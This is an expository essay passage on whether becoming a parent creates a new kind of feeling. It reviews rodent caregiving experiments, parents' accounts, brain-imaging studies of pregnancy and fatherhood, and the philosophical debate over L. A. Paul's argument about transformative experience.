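An animal might also help a pup because the pup's cries are unpleasant. Jamieson and Kohl report that pups' distress calls can be aversive to virgin female mice. The calls activate cells in the lateral habenula, a region involved in negative feelings, and these cells are also active while a mouse retrieves a pup. Damage to this region disrupts retrieval in first-time mothers. A mouse that retrieves a crying pup may therefore be seeking relief from the noise, the pleasure of contact with the pup, or both.

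### Which sense of "new feeling" fits?

The clearest change is that pups and amniotic fluid acquire a value they did not have before. The animal could be having an old feeling toward a new object. This explanation fits both routes to care. Hormones make a ewe seek a smell she used to avoid, and a virgin mouse learns to approach pups after a few hours with them.

The strength of the motivation also changes. Living with pups weakens the brain response that keeps virgins away from them, and nursing mice work harder for pups than virgins do. Experience can also make care more dependable. Jamieson and Kohl report that hunger can lead virgin female mice to neglect or attack pups, but that it does not make them attack if they are already used to pups.

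A mother retrieving a crying pup could be feeling a new mixture of distress at its cries and attraction to its body. The brain evidence is consistent with this but does not show that she feels both at once.

Hormones can bring on maternal behaviour without prior experience of pups, as we would expect of a late-maturing state. But young mice and virgins already have much of the machinery for care. In mice, certain cells develop a sensitivity to oxytocin with motherhood, which makes care more reliable. That sensitivity might give mothers a pleasure that virgins never feel, or it might only make a familiar pleasure easier to evoke.

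These experiments give little reason to think that experience creates a new kind of feeling in the animals. Some virgins with no experience of pups approach them readily when experimenters silence the pathway that keeps them away, and others begin to care for pups after a change in their hormones. The attraction can therefore arise without living with pups. Experience could still add something to how the animals feel about pups, but the results can be explained without assuming that it does.

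The experiments mostly measured what animals approached, worked for or looked after. For sugar, researchers can at least compare such behaviour with a rat's "liking" reactions. They have no similar measure for pups, so it is uncertain whether even an eager mother feels pleasure.

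## Do human parents acquire a new feeling?

Human parents, unlike rats and mice, can describe how their feelings change. Before the blogger Jeff Kaufman became a parent, he cared about children only in the way he cared about people in general. In *Predicting Parental Emotional Changes?* (2022), he recalls that in the first few days of his daughter Lily's life he came to care about her deeply, and found her far more cuddly and interesting than he had expected. Over the next few months, other people's children also became more interesting and precious to him, though less so than Lily. He also began to react strongly to reading about harm to children.

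### What the reports suggest

Kaufman's change towards other people's children fits the "new object" sense. He already had the feeling for Lily, and came to have it, less strongly, for children who had not evoked it before. His love for Lily is harder to classify. It may be a love he already felt for other people, now directed at a baby, or a much stronger version of his earlier goodwill towards children. He does not say that it felt unlike every earlier love.

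Kaufman quotes two parents who compare the change to flipping a switch. The essayist Paul Graham felt protective towards all children almost as soon as his first child was born, and attributes this partly to chemical changes. A woman named Maia had not found babies very cute or interesting, but found her own extremely cute and interesting as soon as she gave birth. She says the change felt like puberty, as if she had gained a "completely new biological drive".

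Both reports suggest a late-maturing state. Maia's comparison is useful because she has been through both changes, although she relied on her memory of puberty. She describes a drive, which is a form of wanting, so her pleasure in her baby might still be of a familiar kind. Graham was never pregnant, so pregnancy hormones cannot explain his change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* quotes the novelist Zadie Smith, who writes that her child is mostly not a pleasure but a joy, which she calls a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight". Adults have usually felt all three before, so this could be a new mixture of familiar feelings. The mixture may also be familiar to Smith, with only its daily presence new, because she says that she has come to recognise it as joy and must now find a way to live with it daily.

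All four reports make sense without a new kind of feeling, though none of them rules one out.

### What pregnancy does to the brain

In 2017, Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues compared brain scans of 25 women taken before and after their first pregnancy. The women had lost grey matter, the tissue that contains nerve cell bodies, across large parts of the cortex. According to *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period*, the loss lasted at least two years. Many of the affected areas help people understand what others think and feel, and some also responded to the mother's own baby. *Do Pregnancy-Induced Brain Changes Reverse?* found that some of the loss remained after six years, but it followed only seven mothers.

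Losing grey matter does not have to mean losing abilities, since adolescents also lose it as their brains become more specialised. *Characterizing the Brain Structural Adaptations Across the Motherhood Transition* reports that pregnancy flattens the cortex in a similar way to adolescence. This gives some support to Maia's comparison with puberty, though similar changes in the brain's shape need not feel alike.

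Pritschet, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroanatomical changes observed over the course of a human pregnancy*, scanned one 38-year-old woman 26 times, from three weeks before conception until two years after she gave birth. As the pregnancy advanced and her levels of oestradiol and progesterone rose, her grey matter shrank in 80 per cent of the 400 areas of cortex that they measured. Below the cortex, the region that changed most closely in step with the pregnancy includes the hypothalamus, which contains the area that rodents need for maternal care. The orbitofrontal cortex, which helps register how good or bad things are, kept roughly the same volume, though it could still have started to work differently. One woman's brain also may not be typical.

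*Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* describes a 2025 study by Camila Servin-Barthet and colleagues of 127 women in their first pregnancy, 20 of their female partners and 32 women without children. The partners were becoming parents without being pregnant. Only the pregnant women lost a large amount of grey matter and regained part of it after the birth, and these changes followed their oestrogen levels. The difference between the groups makes pregnancy a better explanation for the large loss than the prospect of having a child, though with only 20 partners, the study could have missed small changes in them.

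Hoekzema's group had already found a similar link with hormones. *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity* compared 40 new mothers with 40 childless women and found that the brain changes were related mainly to oestradiol in the last three months of pregnancy, not to stress or sleep. These changes also predicted how strongly the mothers bonded with their babies.

A second pregnancy changes the brain again. *The effects of a second pregnancy on women's brain structure and function* (Straathof, Halmans and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 women having a first child, 30 having a second and 40 without children. In the areas that shrank, the median loss was 3.1 per cent in a first pregnancy and 2.8 per cent in a second. A first pregnancy affected an area of cortex 79 per cent larger than a second did, but a second had more effect on networks for movement and for attention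 to the surroundings.

A second pregnancy had weaker effects than a first on the brain networks that people use to understand themselves and others, and these effects had less widespread links with bonding. Weaker effects would be expected if the changes in a first pregnancy simply switched on a permanent love of babies. But Straathof and colleagues found no significant difference between first-time and second-time mothers in their reported bonds with their babies, so the same strength of attachment can follow different amounts of brain change.

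### Parents who were never pregnant

Fathers' brains change too, though less. Good Good Good's *Fatherhood changes men's brains, according to before-and-after MRI scans* describes a study of 40 men in Spain and California before and after they became fathers. Their brains changed in ways that those of 17 childless men did not. Darby Saxbe, a leading researcher on fathers' brains, told PsyPost in *Fatherhood alters brain structure increasing both bonding and mental health risks* that first-time fathers' cortical grey matter shrank by about 1 per cent on average.

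These changes may be related to how fathers respond to their own children. *The Paternal Transition Entails Neuroanatomic Adaptations* followed 20 men from before conception until after the birth and compared them with 17 childless men. The new fathers lost volume in the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain. Those who lost more had stronger brain responses to pictures of their own baby than to those of an unknown baby.

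Daneshnia, Losse and colleagues (2026), in *The paternal brain*, scanned 25 fathers six times, starting in the first week after the birth. The fathers lost grey matter mainly in the first six weeks, and some areas grew from about the twelfth week. Yet their reported attachment to their babies hardly changed. Their average score for pleasure in interacting with the baby was 21.0 at three weeks and 21.9 at 24 weeks, though their pleasure may have grown before they first answered the questions. The study had no scans from before the birth and no childless men, so it cannot show how much of the brain change came from fatherhood.

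Studying adoptive parents separates the effects of care from those of pregnancy more clearly. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* (Giannotti, Gemignani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment in which Eyal Abraham and colleagues scanned the brains of parents watching videos of parents with infants. The participants were mothers who did most of the childcare, their male partners, and gay fathers who were their children's main carers. In the gay fathers, the amygdala was as active as in the mothers, and an area that helps people understand others was as active as in the other fathers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had stronger connections between the two areas.

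The gay fathers' brain responses, behaviour towards their children and oxytocin levels were similar whether they were biological or adoptive parents. A man can therefore develop much of the usual parental brain response without pregnancy or a genetic tie. But the amygdala responds to many things that matter to a person, including threats, so its activity does not show that the fathers enjoyed the videos as much as the mothers did.

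Caring for a child also changes hormones. Daneshnia and colleagues cite findings that fathers have less testosterone and more prolactin than other men. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* suggests that fathers rely more than birth mothers on experience with their infants, but it also notes these hormonal changes. When a father's feelings change after weeks of care, he may have learned to value his baby, or the care may have changed his hormones and so activated an inherited feeling.

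Hormones and hands-on care may also matter at different times for mothers. *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions* found that mothers' brain volume was related to oestradiol only at six weeks after the birth, and to their attachment only at 12 and 24 weeks. This would make sense if hormones prepared the brain and experience then shaped it. But Howard (2026), in *How caring for a child may reshape your brain*, points out that researchers still don't know which changes come from hormones and which from hands-on care. They know even less about adoptive parents.

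### How people without children respond to babies

People without children are strongly attracted to babies, which suggests that parenthood does not create this attraction. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces*, review evidence that babies' large heads, big eyes and small noses quickly attract adults' attention and make them smile. Even children aged three to six rate faces with these features as cuter. Experience can affect the attraction long before parenthood, since adults who grew up with siblings like the faces of infants and children more than other adults do, especially if the siblings were close to them in age.

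Luo and colleagues also list an experiment that recorded the brain's electrical responses to unfamiliar babies in 24 parents, 19 people in love and 22 single people. Some responses were larger in the parents and the people in love than in the single people, so stronger responses to babies are not unique to parents. People in love may be more responsive to social signals in general, or people who respond strongly to others may be more likely to fall in love and have children.

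Parents and non-parents also respond to infants' sounds in partly similar and partly different ways. *An exploratory fMRI study on the association of parental involvement in childcare* (Rigo, Giannotti and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Jurriaan Witteman and colleagues of brain responses to crying. Both parents and non-parents responded in areas involved in emotion and action, but with different patterns of activity. *Neurocognitive processing of infant stimuli in mothers and non-mothers* compared 35 mothers of four-month-old babies with 18 women without young children. The mothers looked at infants for longer, smiled more at infants' laughter and rated infants' sounds more positively.

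However, mothers don't rate everything about babies more positively. In *Maternal status regulates cortical responses to the body odor of newborns* (2013), Lundström, Mathe and colleagues asked 30 women to smell shirts that newborns had worn for two nights. Fifteen of the women had given birth three to six weeks earlier, and the other 15 had never given birth. None smelled her own baby's shirt, and the experimenters did not tell them what the smell was. Both groups rated the smell an average of 6.4 out of 10 for pleasantness, where 5 was neutral.

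The mothers' brains nevertheless showed more activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and in part of the caudate nucleus, which is involved in learning from rewards. The mothers may have found the smell more important without finding it more pleasant. They were also more used to the smell of newborns and, on average, six years older, though Lundström and colleagues adjusted for age. With only 15 women in each group, the ratings could have missed a modest difference in pleasure.

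The evidence on faces, sounds and smells suggests that parenthood mostly strengthens an existing attraction and directs it at one child. Virgin mice can also prefer pups before they have learned to care for them. But these experiments mostly used unfamiliar babies, whereas Kaufman, Graham and Maia all describe a change that began with their own babies.

### Parents whose feelings don't change as expected

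Kaufman warns that the change doesn't happen to everyone. Some men expect it and are dismayed when it doesn't come, and some women are surprised by how much their feelings change. His own interest in other people's children took months to develop.

Slow bonding has several possible explanations. A parent may be learning to value the baby through feeding, holding and calming it. An inherited state may also take time to develop, as puberty does, or another condition, such as depression, may hide it. Luo and colleagues report that in mothers with postnatal depression, many parts of the brain respond less strongly to infants, and that these mothers rate even average-looking infant faces more negatively than other mothers do. Since depression can dull many pleasures, a depressed mother who feels little for her baby may still be capable of the usual feelings.

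Straathof and colleagues found that mothers whose brains changed less tended to report weaker bonds and more symptoms of depression. This could mean that the brain changes help mothers bond. But the same measure is linked to different outcomes in fathers. PsyPost reports that fathers who lost more grey matter were more involved as parents but also slept worse and had more depression and anxiety. A large change in the brain therefore doesn't show that a parent feels better.

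Cases where a parent never bonds with their child are evidence against the idea that a child's birth reliably triggers parental love in everyone. They don't count against the fixed-stock thesis, because an inherited feeling may need conditions that some parents never meet. They also don't support the growing-stock thesis, because a parent might fail to learn an attachment whether or not it involves a new kind of pleasure.

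Some parents also don't find that a child gives their lives more purpose. In Scientific American's *The neuroscience behind the 'parenting paradox' of happiness*, Anthony Vaccaro describes a study of 88 men who rated how meaningful their lives were during their partner's first pregnancy and again about six months after the birth. About half reported more meaning after the birth and about half reported less, though he and his colleagues had expected most of them to report more.

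This split is good evidence against a large increase in nearly every father, but it doesn't prove that fatherhood made half of them find life less meaningful. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so about half the scores would go up and half would go down even if fatherhood had no effect. A sense of meaning is also partly a judgement about whether life is coherent and has a purpose, so a father could love his baby in a way he has never loved anyone and still feel that his life has stopped making sense.

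Thirty-five of the men also had brain scans before and after the birth. Those with positive feelings about parenting had stronger changes in areas involved in self-control and empathy. Those whose sense of meaning stayed the same or grew had more connectivity in areas that may help people relate emotions to their identity. Enjoying parenthood and finding it meaningful may therefore depend on partly separate processes. Vaccaro also describes German data from 1984 to 2021, in which middle-aged parents were on average as happy as adults without children, but their happiness varied more. This fits better with parenthood affecting people in different ways than with it giving everyone the same new pleasure.

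### Do parents' values change?

Parenthood might also change what people care about beyond their own families. Kerry and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental and cross-cultural evidence*, studied social conservatism, which prioritizes safety, stability and traditional family values. In a survey of 2,610 people in ten countries and another of 426,444 people around the world, parents and people more motivated to care for children tended to be more socially conservative. Parenthood also accounted for most of the tendency for older people to be more conservative.

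Surveys cannot show that having children made these people conservative, because conservative people may be more likely to have children. One of the researchers told Tulane University that the team had controlled for every other explanation it could think of (*Having children makes parents more conservative, study finds*). These controls make the link more convincing, but researchers can only adjust for things they have measured.

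Kerry and colleagues also tried to make people think like parents. Those who engaged strongly with a childcare task gave more conservative answers. However, the experimenters could decide who did the task but not who engaged with it, so the people who engaged strongly may have differed from the others from the start.

Even if parenthood does make people more conservative, it may do so by giving an existing feeling a new object rather than by creating a new feeling. A father who now worries about his daughter's safety may support stricter laws out of the same fear of harm that once led him to lock his bicycle.

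### Why scans and testimony don't settle the question

A scan can show that a mother's brain has changed, but not what the change feels like. Activity in a reward area is only indirect evidence of pleasure, as Lundström and colleagues acknowledge. It also does little to identify a new kind of pleasure, because two different pleasures could activate the same area. If a baby activates an unusual area, the activity may reflect a new thought or urge rather than a new feeling.

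Changes in brain volume are even weaker evidence about feelings. Mothers have less grey matter in the months after birth, but *Enduring maternal brain changes and their role in mediating motherhood's impact* found that decades later they had more than women without children. This reversal does not by itself show that their love for their children had also reversed.

Parents' testimony has different weaknesses. Most people know that parents are supposed to feel overwhelming love, and Lundström and colleagues warn that this expectation can lead people to describe babies more positively than they experience them. Parents, like everyone else, also find it hard to tell whether two pleasures differ in kind, because memory and introspection are limited.

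### What study would come closest?

The best study would follow people from before they had children and compare groups that differ in pregnancy and caregiving. *Increased activation in the bilateral anterior insulae* suggests studying adoptive mothers, fathers who are the main carers, and people who look after children for a living. Researchers could also include surrogate mothers and, as Servin-Barthet and colleagues did, the female partners of pregnant women.

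| Group | Pregnancy and birth | Daily care | Own child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth mothers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their female partners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adoptive parents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate mothers | Yes | No | No |
| Childcare workers without children | No | Yes | No |
| Other adults without children | No | No | No |

If pregnancy hormones activate a feeling, it should appear in birth mothers and perhaps surrogates soon after the birth, and later or not at all in other caregivers. If daily care matters more, the feeling should grow in partners and adoptive parents as they spend time with the baby. If it also grew in childcare workers, people would not need to be parents to acquire it. Researchers would have to measure hormones in every group, since caring for a baby can change hormone levels.

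Researchers could not randomly assign people to become parents, but they could assign childless volunteers to several months of regular childcare or to other equally demanding work. This would also help answer Kaufman's question of whether something less permanent than parenthood can trigger the change.

To look for a new kind of pleasure, researchers would need to ask about particular pleasures as they happened, before and after the birth. They could have parents smell their own baby, another baby and a favourite food without saying which was which, adjust the smells until all three seemed equally pleasant, and ask whether the pleasantness itself still felt different. The most important comparison would be between people who had cared for babies for equally long and had similar hormone levels, but different earlier lives. If people with different histories consistently gave different answers,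 experience might have shaped the pleasure. Even then, parents could be mistaking a difference between the smells for a difference in the pleasure.

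## Can anyone know what a feeling is worth before having it?

Jeff Kaufman found his newborn daughter far more interesting than he had expected. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (L. A. Paul, 2015) argues that no childless person can know how good or bad being a parent will feel. If Paul is right, nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like. But this would not show that parents acquire a new kind of feeling, because people may also be unable to imagine an inherited feeling before they first have it.

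### Paul's argument

Paul starts from decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. A person estimates how likely and how good each possible outcome of an option is, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose a diner thinks she has a 0.8 chance of enjoying a dish, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 0.2 chance of disliking it, which would be worth −5. The dish's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. She doesn't need exact numbers, but she does need rough ones. Paul argues that for some experiences she cannot have even those:

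1. Some experiences have a character that people can learn only by having them.
2. How good or bad such an experience is for someone depends on that character.
3. So a person who has not had the experience cannot estimate how good or bad it will be for her.
4. She can rationally choose on the basis of what the experience will be like only if she can make that estimate.
5. So she cannot rationally choose or refuse the experience on that basis.

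Paul supports the first step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. In Jackson's version, she knows every scientific fact about colour. Yet when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts leave something out. Paul needs only the weaker claim that Mary could not have learned what red looks like inside the room.

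Before she leaves, Mary also doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if she knew that it would bring her joy, Paul says, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. She therefore cannot tell how good seeing red would be.

Paul thinks that a childless person is in Mary's position, because she has never seen and touched her own newborn. Pregnancy, birth, hormones and exhaustion make the experience even less like anything she has known. Parenthood usually also changes what people care about, which is why Paul calls it a transformative experience. A childless person might guess correctly how she would feel, but that would not make her choice rational. Nor is it rational for someone to stay childless because she is sure she would hate being a parent. Paul even concludes that it is not rational for people who cannot have children to grieve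 for the happiness they think they have missed, though she does not call their response wrong or blameworthy.

### Unimaginable feelings can be inherited

Paul's argument is about what people can know, whereas the fixed-stock thesis is about where their feelings come from. Mary, for example, has normal colour vision, as Kind (2018) notes in *What Imagination Teaches*. She had the capacity to see red all along, even though she could not imagine it. Similarly, a child may be unable to imagine sexual desire although she will develop it at puberty. In incentive learning, too, tasting a drink revealed its value to rats without creating it.

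Paul also thinks that nobody can know what Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, tastes like without trying it or something very similar. But as with a first mango, the pleasure may be familiar even though the taste is new. Mary's joy at seeing red could also be a familiar joy combined with a new sensation. Paul suggests that hormones may contribute to the new experience of becoming a parent, which would fit an inherited state that matures late. Her argument could therefore succeed even if parents inherit every kind of pleasure they feel.

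### Can similar experiences teach us enough?

In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that pregnancy and parenthood are unimaginable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people can get some evidence about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent.

Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, imagines instead that Mary's room is pink. Mary would then know how she feels about a colour similar to red, so she could make a reasonable guess about how she would feel about red. Krishnamurthy thinks most people considering parenthood are like this Mary. They have already looked after other people, played with them and been angry with them, and parenthood consists largely of such experiences.

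Paul replies that looking after other people's children is not similar enough to becoming a parent. A babysitter learns how to hold a baby but not what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise her own, and she doesn't go through the same hormonal changes. Paul also suggests that Harman may already have known what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This reply is consistent, but it means that people who have never had children may differ in how much they know about parenthood. If they do, Paul's argument applies only to some of them.

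Krishnamurthy also argues that Paul's standard for similarity is too strict. People can predict whether they will enjoy chocolate ice cream today, even though they have never eaten it on this particular day, in this weather and in this mood. Paul therefore needs to explain why the difference between one's own child and a niece matters more than the difference between two days.

If parental love is a new mixture of joy, fear and tenderness, a childless person has already felt its ingredients, much as Mary in the pink room has seen a colour close to red. But if pregnancy brings on a kind of pleasantness she has never felt, she may be more like Mary in the black-and-white room, able to learn little about the new feeling from her earlier pleasures.

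### Can other people tell us?

People may be able to learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have had a rare experience inside, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent reason to think she would value it too. Similarly, people who have never suffered torture know that it is terrible.

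Behaviour can also provide evidence. Anyone who watches a dog bound along a beach after a seagull can tell that the dog is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

These examples are strong evidence against Paul's claim that people cannot estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepts the Mystery Closet case but sees a problem when people react very differently to the same experience. In their simplified case, half of those who try durian, a foul-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. They say that Mary should estimate her chance of liking it at 50%, and that her choice can then depend on how willing she is to take risks.

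This works only if Mary has no reason to think she is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on an argument by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot assume she has a one-half chance of describing it that way. People considering parenthood may not know which of their differences from other parents matter.

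Parents may also misjudge how parenthood has affected them. Harman considers the objection that parents are glad their children exist, which can be reasonable even if their own lives are worse as a result. A father might mistake this gladness for evidence that parenthood has made his life better. Harman still concludes that it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives.

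Paul and her critics also disagree about how to use such evidence. Paul imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother but learns that she would probably be better off with a child. Paul thinks it would be bizarre for Anne to ignore her own feelings and have a child on that basis. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Anne would not be ignoring her feelings, because the evidence is about how she would feel.

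In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) accepts that people can learn from experts how much they would value an experience, but not what it is like. She argues that predicted happiness still does not settle whether to have the experience, because it may change what a person cares about. For example, she says that people seem happy after a frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, but that this is not a good reason to have one. This is a good objection to choosing only by predicted happiness, but it doesn't show that people cannot predict how happy they will be.

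### Predicting feelings from other facts

In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin (2015) argues that how an experience feels depends on facts about the experience and about the person having it. If we know enough of these facts, we can predict whether the feeling will be good or bad. For example, "supertasters" have more taste buds than most people, and more sensitive ones, so they are less likely to enjoy strong flavours. A supertaster can therefore predict that she will dislike Vegemite, even if she cannot imagine its taste.

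Paul thinks the feeling of being a parent could be so good or bad that it outweighs everything else about having a child. Sharadin replies that if this feeling always decides whether having a child is worthwhile, people need to know only whether it will be good or bad, not how good or bad.

But people are rarely certain even whether a new feeling will be good or bad, and then it matters how good or bad it could be. Suppose a woman has a 0.7 chance of a feeling worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of one worth −50. The feeling will probably be good, but its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8.

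In 2015 Paul thought psychologists knew too little about which characteristics make someone likely to benefit from parenthood. Better research could reduce this problem, but she doubted it would solve it completely. Parenthood might also change the characteristics used to predict whether someone will benefit. Sharadin responds that people can partly predict these changes too. For example, a selfish man who adopts a puppy may become less selfish, but he will not become completely selfless.

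### How far can imagination reach?

Kind describes how people imagine unfamiliar experiences by adding to, subtracting from and modifying familiar ones. She calls this imaginative scaffolding. Someone who has hiked in the desert and seen pictures of an oasis can imagine hiking to one. Similarly, a person with a good imagination might start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

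Paul holds that imagination fails when an experience is of a new kind, but Kind questions what counts as a new kind. An experienced mountaineer may have climbed Kilimanjaro, used ice axes and oxygen masks, and pushed herself to her limit. Yet climbers say that Everest tested them in ways they had not thought possible. Paul denies that eating one more strawberry is a new kind of experience, but if climbing Everest is one for this mountaineer, it is hard to see why eating a particular strawberry is not. Paul therefore needs a clearer way to tell which experiences are of a new kind.

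According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nomy Arpaly thinks the problem is that people have poor imaginations. They often miss details they could have worked out. For example, most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the animal's stomach. People also trust their imaginations too much, as when a family doesn't believe a relative's description of depression.

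Paul accepts that people can improve their imaginations but thinks there are limits. She points out that a Vietnam War veteran would not believe someone who claimed to know from a film what the fighting was like. She therefore recommends giving more weight to the testimony of people who have had such experiences, and she and Arpaly largely agree on this.

Kind's and Arpaly's objections are most convincing when an experience combines familiar parts. They are weaker when someone gains a new sense, because a person blind from birth, for example, may have no visual experience from which to imagine seeing.

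### Is this ordinary uncertainty?

Dougherty and colleagues distinguish between not knowing which experience one will have and not knowing what an experience is like. Someone walking home under a grey sky may not know whether she will get wet, but she knows what both wet and dry walks are like. Decision theory is designed for this first kind of uncertainty. Dougherty and colleagues argue that Mary's choice seems impossible largely because she faces the same kind, since she does not know whether red will frighten or delight her.

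Paul replies that even the rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown require some idea of how good or bad the outcomes are. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use it to choose a plain steak over an unusual seafood dish, because she has eaten bad steak and bad seafood before. But if she has never eaten anything like Vegemite, she does not know how unpleasant it might be. She can label the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" without knowing how delicious or disgusting it would be.

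However, if Paul is right, the problem spreads to many ordinary choices. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that someone asks Mary on her first date. The date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so under decision theory she must give parenthood a value. If she can't, she can't rationally decide whether to go on the date.

Paul later focused on high-stakes choices where people's testimony conflicts and the experience may change what the chooser cares about. Dougherty and colleagues agree that such choices are difficult, but argue that conflicting evidence and changing preferences cause problems even when the experience is familiar.

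### Do we need to know exactly what it is like?

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen accepts for the sake of argument that people cannot know exactly what a transformative experience will be like. But he thinks they don't need to, because only how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is makes it good or bad as an experience. He later broadens this to include moods such as calm, and absorption in an activity, because they also contribute to happiness.

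On this view, someone can estimate the value of trying durian without being able to imagine the fruit's taste. Kauppinen points out that eating durian will not be as horrible as having a tooth pulled or as enjoyable as winning a Nobel prize. That leaves a wide range, but it is enough for a rough estimate.

Paul claims in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the value of an experience goes beyond pleasure and pain. She thinks a rich experience that combines beliefs, emotions and desires can have a value of its own. She also assumes that an experience has this kind of value only if it correctly represents the world or comes about in the right way.

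To test the first claim, Kauppinen looks for a rich experience that is valuable without being pleasant. Suppose someone watches *Macbeth* attentively but neither enjoys it nor gains anything from it afterwards. Kauppinen sees nothing good for her in this experience. If she learns something about human nature from the play, the knowledge may be good for her, but then the experience is valuable only as a means to it. He adds that torture could also be a rich experience, but that its richness would not make it better.

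Kauppinen argues that novelty is valuable for similar reasons. Seeing red for the first time would be good for Mary because it would delight her. But if someone showed her a slightly different shade every day for the rest of her life, she would have many new experiences and probably little enjoyment.

His argument about reality rests on the premise that the value of an experience, considered only as an experience, depends on what it is like to have it. A perfect illusion feels exactly like the real experience, so the two must be equally good as experiences. The real one may still be better for other reasons, such as giving the person knowledge or a real friendship. Paul can reject the premise because she thinks the value of an experience also depends on its connection to the world.

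The *Macbeth* example is more persuasive, but grief is a harder case for Kauppinen. A widow may not want to lose her grief, even though it is painful. Paul could say that grieving is valuable in itself. Kauppinen could reply that the widow values her love for her husband, and that the pain is a bad part of something she has good reason to want. We can't tell from her reluctance which explanation is right.

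Kauppinen must assume that an experience is good as an experience only insofar as it contributes to happiness, and that people can estimate this contribution in advance. The second assumption is easier to defend if all pleasures share one quality of pleasantness. Mary would already have felt that quality in her room, so she would only need to estimate how much of it seeing red would give her. But Kauppinen leaves open the possibility that there are many kinds of pleasantness. If there are, someone who has never felt one of these kinds would have to rely on people who have, as Mill's test relies on experienced judges.

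Paul must assume either that experiences have value beyond their pleasantness, or that people cannot estimate the worth of some kinds of pleasantness without feeling them. Neither assumption requires experience to create a new kind of pleasantness, since people could inherit the capacity for a kind they have not yet felt.

### Choosing for other reasons

Kauppinen also argues that in major life choices, other things usually matter more than how good the resulting experiences are. When Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he could not have known what his life there would be like, but he could have known that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one. In *Transformative decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) also challenge the central role Paul gives to felt value.

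Krishnamurthy gives the example of a culture with only two surviving members. One of them may have a child to keep the culture alive, whatever parenthood feels like. Paul agrees that someone who disregards what parenthood will be like can choose rationally, but she says people do not usually decide this way.

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Kauppinen objects that this discovery is worth too little to settle the choice. In his invented example, finding out what parenthood is like is worth 10 units, while being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100. People who remain childless also discover something, since they learn what it is like to grow old without children.

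### How well do people predict their feelings?

Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings "affective forecasting". Kauppinen cites a 2003 review by Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who found that the most common error is to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. After failing to get a job, breaking up with a partner or losing a limb, people usually return to roughly their ordinary level of happiness sooner than they expected.

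Kauppinen concludes that most difficult life choices make little lasting difference to how good people feel, so it matters less that people cannot predict their experiences exactly. He recognises exceptions, such as caring for a severely disabled child without enough support, but thinks people can know in advance that this is hard. His conclusion is less secure for individuals than for averages, because a few people may stay unhappy even if most recover. The research also shows that people often make poor predictions about ordinary events, so transformative experiences may not be a special problem.

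According to a review of the debate by Villiger (2024), a later meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If people could judge the value of an experience only after having had that kind of experience, their predictions about transformative outcomes should have been worse. The result counts against Paul, unless she means a kind of value that predictions of feelings do not measure.

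However, the predictions could have been equally accurate and still poor. Some may also come true because expecting to enjoy something can increase the enjoyment, as when wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good. Villiger has argued that optimistic expectations can improve a transformative experience in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) of how people reason about unfamiliar experiences. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can estimate how much she will like it from her experience of green and red ones, or of other fruit if she has never eaten any grapes. Zimmerman and Ullman conclude that "people can make informed decisions about trying unfamiliar things". But unlike trying a new grape, becoming a parent may not closely resemble anything a person has done before, and it is very hard to undo.

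The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence from Barron and colleagues (2013) that people evaluate new options by drawing on several memories at once. This suggests that people may judge even a transformative choice by what they already value. Paul has since worked on the question with psychologists, proposing a computational framework for when a new experience gives someone new knowledge (with Ongchoco and colleagues, 2024). With Zoh and Crockett (2024), she examined how transformative decisions can be affected by "evaluability bias", the tendency to give more weight to whatever is easier to evaluate. A couple deciding whether to have a child might therefore give too much weight to the sleep and income they would lose, and too little to a love they find hard to imagine.

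## What does the answer change for theories of how values are formed and learned?

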